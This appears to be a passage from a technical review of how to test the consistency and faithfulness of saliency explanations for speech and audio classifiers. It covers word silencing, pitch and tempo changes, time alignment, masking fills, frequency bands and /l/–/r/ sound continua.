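Only the time shift preserves meaning for every task. In the last column, the correct answer can be unclear because someone has to decide whether a real voice still counts as real after software slows it down.

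In music, too, whether a change preserves meaning depends on the task. *Evaluation of CNN-based Automatic Music Tagging Models* (2020) treats a pitch shift of one semitone, or a change of tempo by a factor of about 1.41, as a deformation that a good tagging model should withstand. A one-semitone shift doesn't change a song's genre, but it does change the correct answer for a model that identifies the key.

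### Words and tone of voice

In *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2024) measured how words affect a speech model's predictions separately from how the voice and the room affect them. They explained the predictions of wav2vec 2.0 on English smart-home commands and actors' emotional speech, and those of XLS-R, a multilingual model, on Italian commands.

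They used WhisperX, a version of Whisper that adds word timings, to find where each word starts and ends. They then silenced words, either one at a time or in the random combinations that LIME uses. In "Turn up the bedroom heat", "up" scored 0.545 for the action "increase", and "bedroom" scored 0.997 for the location.

For a property $p$ of the whole recording, such as pitch, they made a set $X_p$ of altered copies and averaged the drop in the model's confidence $P_k$ in the predicted class $k$:

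$$r(x,p)=\frac{1}{|X_p|}\sum_{\tilde x\in X_p}\big[P_k(x)-P_k(\tilde x)\big]$$

The copies lasted 55 to 145% as long as the original, had a pitch up to five semitones higher or lower, contained one of eleven levels of white noise, or had the echo of one of five simulated rooms. These are the scores for three recordings:

| Recording and predicted class | Faster | Slower | Lower pitch | Higher pitch | Echo | Noise |
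|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Turn up the bedroom heat", increase | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| "It's really romantic", happy | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| "What am I gonna do, huh?", sad | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.09 |

Tempo and pitch matter less for the command than for the emotions. On average over 50 recordings of each class, the model's confidence in "happy" depended on both pitch and tempo, while its confidence in "sad" depended on tempo but hardly at all on pitch. The list of permitted changes may therefore have to differ between classes of the same task.

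However, these scores measure the model's response, not whether the correct answer changed. Lowering the pitch of the recording "It's really romantic" by half a semitone cut the model's confidence in "happy" from 0.95 to 0.329, and the model chose "neutral" instead. That is a change of about 3%, for example from 200 to 194 Hz. The speaker is still laughing, and most listeners would presumably still call the recording happy. A consistency metric that keeps only pairs with the same predicted label would discard this pair.

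Averaging over all strengths also hides the strength at which the model's output starts to change. Nine of the eleven noise levels have a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels or less, meaning the noise has at least a tenth of the power of the speech. The noise scores therefore mostly describe heavy noise. For the command, Pastor and colleagues also show the result at each strength, and shifting the pitch changed the prediction only at three semitones or more. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel in the average. If half the copies raise the confidence by 0.2 and half lower it by 0.2, the score is zero.

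Keeping only the highest-scoring words and silencing the rest lowered the model's confidence by 0.05 to 0.17 for commands and by 0.26 to 0.31 for emotions. This suggests that word scores leave out more of the evidence for emotions than for commands, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

Pastor and colleagues computed word scores only for the original recordings, so they did not measure consistency. To measure it, they would only need to compute the scores again for every altered copy that keeps its label. The four kinds of change produce 54 copies, which makes 55 versions including the original. For a five-word command, each version takes six runs of the model, one with nothing silenced and one with each word silenced in turn, so the test would take at most 330 runs per command.

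### Matching two recordings in time

Changing the volume or adding noise doesn't move anything in a recording, so the saliency maps for the original and changed versions already line up. If the recording is shifted in time, shifting the map back realigns it. If software changes the tempo, stretching the map by the same factor does the same. When a person says the sentence again, no single stretch factor aligns the two maps.

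Take a two-second recording of "Turn up the bedroom heat" in which "bedroom" lasts from 0.80 to 1.40 seconds, and an explainer that marks exactly this word. Software shortens the recording to 1.60 seconds, which moves "bedroom" to 0.64–1.12 seconds. A person who says the command in 1.60 seconds might hurry through the first three words, so that "bedroom" lasts from 0.50 to 1.05 seconds. The explainer marks "bedroom" correctly each time. The table shows the overlap between the marked stretches, as the time they share divided by the time they cover together:

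| Fast version | No correction | Stretched to 2 seconds | Matched by word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.42 | 1 | 1 |
| Person speaking faster | 0.28 | 0.66 | 1 |

Stretching a map can also change its totals. At one frame per 20 milliseconds (ms), "bedroom" has 30 frames in the original and 24 in the software's fast version. If the word's total score is 0.6 in both, the average frame scores 0.020 in the original and 0.025 in the fast version. Stretching the fast map to 30 frames while keeping the average at 0.025 raises the total to 0.75. Multiplying the stretched scores by 24/30 brings the total back to 0.6.

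Word matching needs a reliable transcript. WhisperX got 1.7% of the words wrong on the English commands but 15.8% on the emotional speech. Word matching also reduces each word to one score, so it does not detect when a highlight moves from the /b/ of "bedroom" to its last vowel.

Dynamic time warping avoids both limits. It splits each recording into a sequence of short frames, compares every frame of one with every frame of the other, and finds the alignment with the smallest total difference that runs through both from start to end without going backwards. One frame may match several, so a long vowel can correspond to a short one. The method needs no transcript, but noise or a different voice can cause wrong matches because it compares sounds, not words.

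The warping must match frames by their sounds, not their saliency scores. Suppose two saliency maps of the same recording are 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 0. Matching by score lines up the two peaks, so the distance is zero even though the explainer marked different moments. Matching by sound pairs each frame with itself, so the distance reflects the disagreement.

### Measurements so far

Few published studies seem to compare the saliency maps of a recording before and after such changes. Ranjan and colleagues do this for speech recognisers, and require the recogniser to produce the same token both times. They define similarity as "cosine similarity or rank correlation" but don't specify which they used. Their score also needs a way to match tokens between transcripts, because if noise makes the recogniser insert a token at the start, the fifth token of one transcript corresponds to the sixth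 of the other.

*TRACE* (2026) tests models that answer questions about audio and measures how much of the explanation falls on the sound the question is about. This share averaged 0.259 to 0.306 across models, and it moved by 0.092 to 0.107 when the audio changed in ways that should not affect the answer. That shift is about a third of the share itself, although the paper describes it as small. AF-Next was stable under these harmless changes but often gave the same answer when the answer should have changed. Qwen3 was less stable, though it responded more to real changes.

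The clearest evidence about alignment comes from general time series, not speech. *CoLaX* (2026) adds noise, rescales the signal, or shifts it by one to five time steps, and keeps only the copies with the same predicted label. The average rank correlation between maps was 0.989 for noise, 0.985 for rescaling and 0.961 for shifts. For shifts, the top-scoring parts of the two maps overlapped by only 0.72, and *CoLaX* suggests that the important patterns may simply have moved. Movement alone could lower the overlap about this much. If an explainer marks a run of 20 time steps and the signal moves by three, the two runs share 17 of the 23 steps they cover, an overlap of 0.74. Shifting the map back before comparing would show how much of the loss comes from a real change in the explanation.

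*Explanation Space* (2024) compares nine explainers on recordings of spoken digits. All nine had lower values on its robustness measure, where lower means steadier, when they explained time and frequency together than when they explained the waveform. For Integrated Gradients, the values were 0.00003 and 0.00026. This may be a real advantage of spectrograms, but the two kinds of explanation differ in the number and size of their attribution scores, and robustness measures often depend on both.

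### What to put in place of a silenced word

Pastor and colleagues silence a word by setting its samples to zero, which keeps the recording at its original length. But a model can interpret the silence as part of the speech. A short silence can mean that the speaker has closed their lips for a /p/, and listeners can hear "split" when someone inserts a brief silence after the /s/ of "slit". A sudden cut to zero can also produce a click. The change in the model's confidence then reflects both the loss of the word and the effect of the gap that replaced it.

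The gap matters especially when the experimenter has added noise. A stretch of zeros resembles a pause in a quiet recording, but in a noisy one the background cuts out and returns, which rarely happens in ordinary recordings. The word scores may therefore change even if the model relies on the same words in both versions. Filling the gap with noise as loud as each recording's background would reduce this difference.

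In *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?*, Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used noise for this reason when they tested explanations of a fake-voice detector. The noise had the same variance as the recording, and the detector's training data had included noise. A fill that scales with the recording also suits tests of volume, because a fixed-level fill would become louder relative to the speech as the speech got quieter.

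Even with a sensible fill, it was unclear which explainer to trust. Replacing the parts that GradientSHAP ranked highest disrupted the detector more than replacing the parts ranked highest by any of the other three explainers. But on partly fake recordings, GradientSHAP was the only explainer that gave the fake parts less weight per moment than the real parts. The difference was modest, with 40% of GradientSHAP's total score falling on the fake parts, compared with 42 to 45% for the others.

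Explainers that learn from random masks also suffer from sampling noise. *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening* (2020) reran an audio version of LIME five times on each excerpt and found that the method needed about 50,000 altered copies to give stable explanations of a singing-voice detector. If the masks silence whole words instead, a five-word command has only 32 combinations of silenced and audible words, so an experimenter can run them all and avoid sampling.

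*AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) compares three ways of replacing parts of an input, using images, audio and recordings of electrical brain activity (EEG). The first sets the values to zero. The second, interpolation, fills the gap with plausible values based on the surroundings. The third, which gives the method its name (Adversarial Information Masking), takes the values from an adversarial copy of the input, which has small changes that make the model fail. The researchers chose the size of these changes so that replacing the entire input reduced the model's accuracy to about chance.

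For each method, they replaced the highest-scoring parts first and measured accuracy as they went, then started again with the lowest-scoring parts. If an explanation is faithful, the model should fail much sooner in the first case. Their area between the two curves is

$$\mathrm{ABC}=\frac{\bar A_{\text{low}}-\bar A_{\text{high}}}{A_0-A_{\text{all}}}$$

where $A_0$ is the accuracy on the original inputs and $A_{\text{all}}$ the accuracy after replacing everything. $\bar A_{\text{low}}$ and $\bar A_{\text{high}}$ are the average accuracies while replacing the lowest-scoring and the highest-scoring parts, in steps that go up to half of the input. Random scores should give an area of zero. These are some of the results for audio:

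| Input | Explainer | Adversarial values | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | Gradient, absolute values | 0.261 | 0.078 | 0.108 |
| | Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.174 | 0.307 | 0.302 |
| | Random | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Spectrogram | Gradient, with signs | 0.003 | 0.657 | 0.267 |
| | Gradient, absolute values | 0.427 | 0.367 | 0.228 |
| | Random | 0.001 | 0.088 | 0.002 |

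On spectrograms, the gradient with its signs kept scores highest of all explainers when the fill is interpolation and lowest, near zero, when the fill is adversarial replacement. An explainer's rank can therefore depend on the choice of fill.

Hsieh and colleagues conclude that adversarial replacement is less biased than replacement with zeros or interpolated values, because random explanations score closer to zero. For audio, it has this advantage only over interpolation, since random explanations already score near zero when values are replaced with zeros. The advantage over zeros comes from the EEG data, where random explanations scored up to 0.126 with zeros and at most 0.003 with adversarial values.

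A fill can pass the random test and still favour one type of explainer. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the model's error with respect to part $i$, replacing $x_i$ changes the error by roughly $g_i$ times the change in $x_i$. Replacing $x_i$ with zero therefore changes the error by about $-x_i g_i$, which favours explainers that multiply the gradient by the input. An adversarial copy moves $x_i$ by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the error, so the error changes by about $\epsilon|g_i|$, and ranking the parts by absolute gradient is nearly ideal by construction. The waveform results fit this explanation, since the absolute gradient does best under adversarial replacement and Integrated Gradients does best under zeros. The spectrogram results under zeros do not fit it, because the plain gradient does better than the versions that multiply by the input.

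A consistency metric should use the same fill for the gaps in both recordings, and a second test should use a different fill. If the word scores are consistent when the gaps contain noise but not when they contain zeros, the gaps are probably causing the inconsistency.

### Removing bands of frequencies

A change can also affect a recording's frequencies without moving anything in time. Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations identify the frequencies that a model uses. Their model listens to 14 types of machine, such as fans and gearboxes, and detects unusual sounds. They divided the spectrogram into five bands, each 1,600 Hz wide, set one band at a time to zero, and measured the change in the model's output. They then correlated these changes with the average score that each explainer gave to the bands:

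| Explainer | Average rank correlation | Range across machines |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.529 to 0.976 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | −0.253 to 0.922 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.530 | 0.353 to 0.949 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 | 0.090 to 0.751 |

Occlusion's lead comes partly from the test itself, as Buck and colleagues acknowledge, because both blank out parts of the spectrogram and record the change. The paper is also unclear about which model produced the changes. Its overview describes training a new model without each band, while the later formula only compares outputs for the original and altered spectrograms. This matters because a new model can learn to perform well without a band that the old one relied on. On one set of machines, removing the highest band and retraining improved detection, raising the area under the ROC curve (a standard measure) from 73.5% to 76.8%.

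Scores for each frequency band would suit a consistency test for file compression and phone lines, which mostly discard high frequencies. A traditional phone line carries little above 3,400 Hz, yet people still understand the words. If an explanation of a speech-command model assigned most of the importance to frequencies above that limit, and the model gave the same answer over the phone, then either the model used other parts of the signal for the phone version or the explanation was wrong. Removing the same frequencies from the original recording would help show which.

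Comparing saliency maps before and after a pitch shift requires aligning them in frequency as well as in time. Raising a recording by five semitones multiplies every frequency by about 1.33, so energy at 1,500 Hz moves to about 2,000 Hz, from the first band into the second. Moving the saliency map back by the same factor works for the software that Pastor and colleagues used, which shifts all frequencies together. When a person speaks at a higher pitch, the vocal cords vibrate faster, but the resonances of the mouth and throat, which distinguish the vowels, stay roughly where they were, so no single factor can align the two maps.

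### From one speech sound to another

The semantic continuity metric needs inputs that move from one class to another in measured steps. Speech scientists have made such series since the 1950s. *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech* (2017) describes one that Lisker and Abramson used in 1967 to turn /ba/ into /pa/. The two syllables differ in voice onset time, the delay between the opening of the lips and the start of vocal-cord vibration, and each step lengthens this delay slightly.

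People hear such a series as one consonant for several steps and then suddenly as the other, not as a gradual change. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) traces the first demonstration of this effect to Liberman and colleagues in 1957 and lists three signs of it. Listeners switch labels sharply at a boundary, they tell sounds apart better there than their labels alone would predict, and two sounds on opposite sides of the boundary seem further apart to them than two equally spaced sounds on the same side.

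de Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024), in *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, ran a similar series through wav2vec 2.0. They used software to blend "lih" into "rih" in 11 versions, numbered 0 to 10, and compared the model's probabilities for the letters L and R. The model preferred L at one end and R at the other, with a single switch around step 5.

The point at which the model switched from L to R depended on the preceding consonant. English words can start with "tr" but not "tl", and with "sl" but not normally "sr". The model switched to R at step 4 after /t/ but only at step 6 after /s/, which is the same bias people show.

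For a few sounds in the middle, the model preferred some other letter to both L and R. This breaks Huang and colleagues' requirement that the probabilities of the two classes add up to 1. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema consider only the two letters, like a listener who must choose between them. A metric could do the same by dividing the probability of R by the sum of the two probabilities, but it should also report that sum. If the sum is 0.02, an explanation of "R rather than L" is little help in understanding what the model would have written.

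Not every series works on every model. In *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models*, Kirby, Krehan and Gubian (2026) used Mandarin, where a syllable's pitch contour can change the word. For example, "ba" can mean "to take" with a low tone and "father" with a falling tone. They used recordings of 40 speakers to make about 13,700 series, each with 14 steps between these two tones. They trained small classifiers to identify the tone from the internal states of two versions of wav2vec 2.0.

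When a syllable stood alone, the expected S-shaped curve did not appear in any layer of either version. With the version trained to transcribe Mandarin, the classifiers mostly labelled syllables "falling" whatever the contour. Kirby and colleagues had trained the classifiers on syllables from complete sentences, which may explain their poor performance on isolated ones. If confidence barely changes along the series, a consistency metric has nothing to compare the explanations with. Researchers therefore need to check that the model's confidence changes along the series before using it to test an explainer.

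Neither study computed saliency maps, so it is unknown how explanations change along these series. A sharp boundary would cause trouble for a metric that uses only order. Suppose the model's confidence in R stays below 0.01 for the first five sounds, is 0.5 for the sixth, and stays above 0.99 for the last five, with tiny increases within each group of five. An explainer that follows the model closely would return maps that are nearly identical for the first five sounds, change around the sixth, and are again nearly identical to one another for the last five.

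Leaving out the reference sound, there are 45 pairs of sounds. In 29 of them, the confidence differs substantially, and this explainer orders them correctly. In the other 16, small variations in the maps decide the order, so about half of these will be wrong. Kendall's correlation then averages 29/45, or 0.64. An explainer that follows the sound's spectrum and doesn't use the model at all moves a little further from the reference at every step, so it scores a perfect 1 and the metric wrongly ranks it higher.

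Gradients have another weakness here. If the confidence $p$ follows the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, its slope is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99. The gradient map would be faint at the start, strong at the boundary and faint again at the end, so its distance from the reference may rise and then fall. Explaining the logit instead of the probability largely avoids this.

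A better test would use the third sign of categorical perception. It would compare the saliency distance between steps 4 and 6, which lie on either side of the switch, with the distances between steps 1 and 3 and between steps 7 and 9, which are also two steps apart. An explainer that follows the model should show a much larger change between steps 4 and 6 than in the other two pairs, while one that follows the sound should show about the same change in all three.

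The preceding consonant provides a control. The blended sounds are the same after /t/ and after /s/, but the model switches two steps earlier after /t/, so the jump in the explanations should also come two steps earlier. An explainer that responds only to the blended sound would put the jump at the same step after both consonants. At step 5, where the model prefers R after /t/ and L after /s/, a good explanation should probably also give some weight to the first consonant.

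The explanation needs to score frequencies as well as moments in time. English /l/ and /r/ differ mainly in their third resonance, which is much lower for /r/. The consonant occupies the same stretch of time throughout the series, so a map over time could mark it equally strongly at both ends. Only a spectrogram map can show whether the highlight follows the resonance.

### How large is one step?

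Blending software can divide the path from /l/ to /r/ into equal steps, but the steps are equal only in the software's own settings. Comparing waveforms sample by sample doesn't help measure how different the steps sound. Inverting a waveform, by multiplying every sample by −1, changes every sample that isn't zero but normally makes no audible difference. Delaying a 200 Hz tone by 2.5 ms also inverts it.

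Perceptual distances are designed to measure the differences a listener would notice. The simplest ones compare spectrograms whose frequency bands are spaced roughly as in human hearing. PESQ, a telecommunications standard, predicts how listeners would rate the quality of a degraded phone recording by comparing it with the original after correcting for delay and volume. Other measures use neural networks trained on people's judgments of whether two recordings sound the same.

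These distances can show whether noise or compression is faint enough to count as a small change, but they don't measure changes in meaning. A loud hum over "pad the total" is easy to hear but leaves the sentence intact. Replacing the first consonant to make "bad the total" changes the words, even though it alters only a few hundredths of a second of audio. PESQ is especially unsuitable for a series of recordings that shifts gradually from /l/ to /r/, because it measures how degraded the speech is, and a clear /r/ is not a degraded /l/.

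An experimenter can use listening tests to space the sounds so that people tell each neighbouring pair apart equally often. Since people hear differences best near the boundary, this puts more sounds there and fewer at the ends. If the model's boundary is in a similar place, more of the series will fall where its confidence changes, which reduces the problem of the flat ends.

The cosine measure that de Heer Kloots and Zuidema used inside wav2vec 2.0 looks like an automatic alternative. If $d_L$ and $d_R$ are a sound's distances from the clear /l/ and the clear /r/ in one of the model's layers, its similarity to /r/ is

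$$1-\frac{d_R}{d_R+d_L}$$

The measure gives a sound's position between the two ends but not the size of a step. A sound with $d_R=0.1$ and $d_L=0.3$ scores 0.75, and so does one with $d_R=0.2$ and $d_L=0.6$, which is twice as far from both ends. In the model's last layer, the measure crosses from L to R at the same step as the model's output. Using the measure to space the sounds for a test of the same model would therefore build that model's categories into the scale, so the distances should come from listeners or from a different model.
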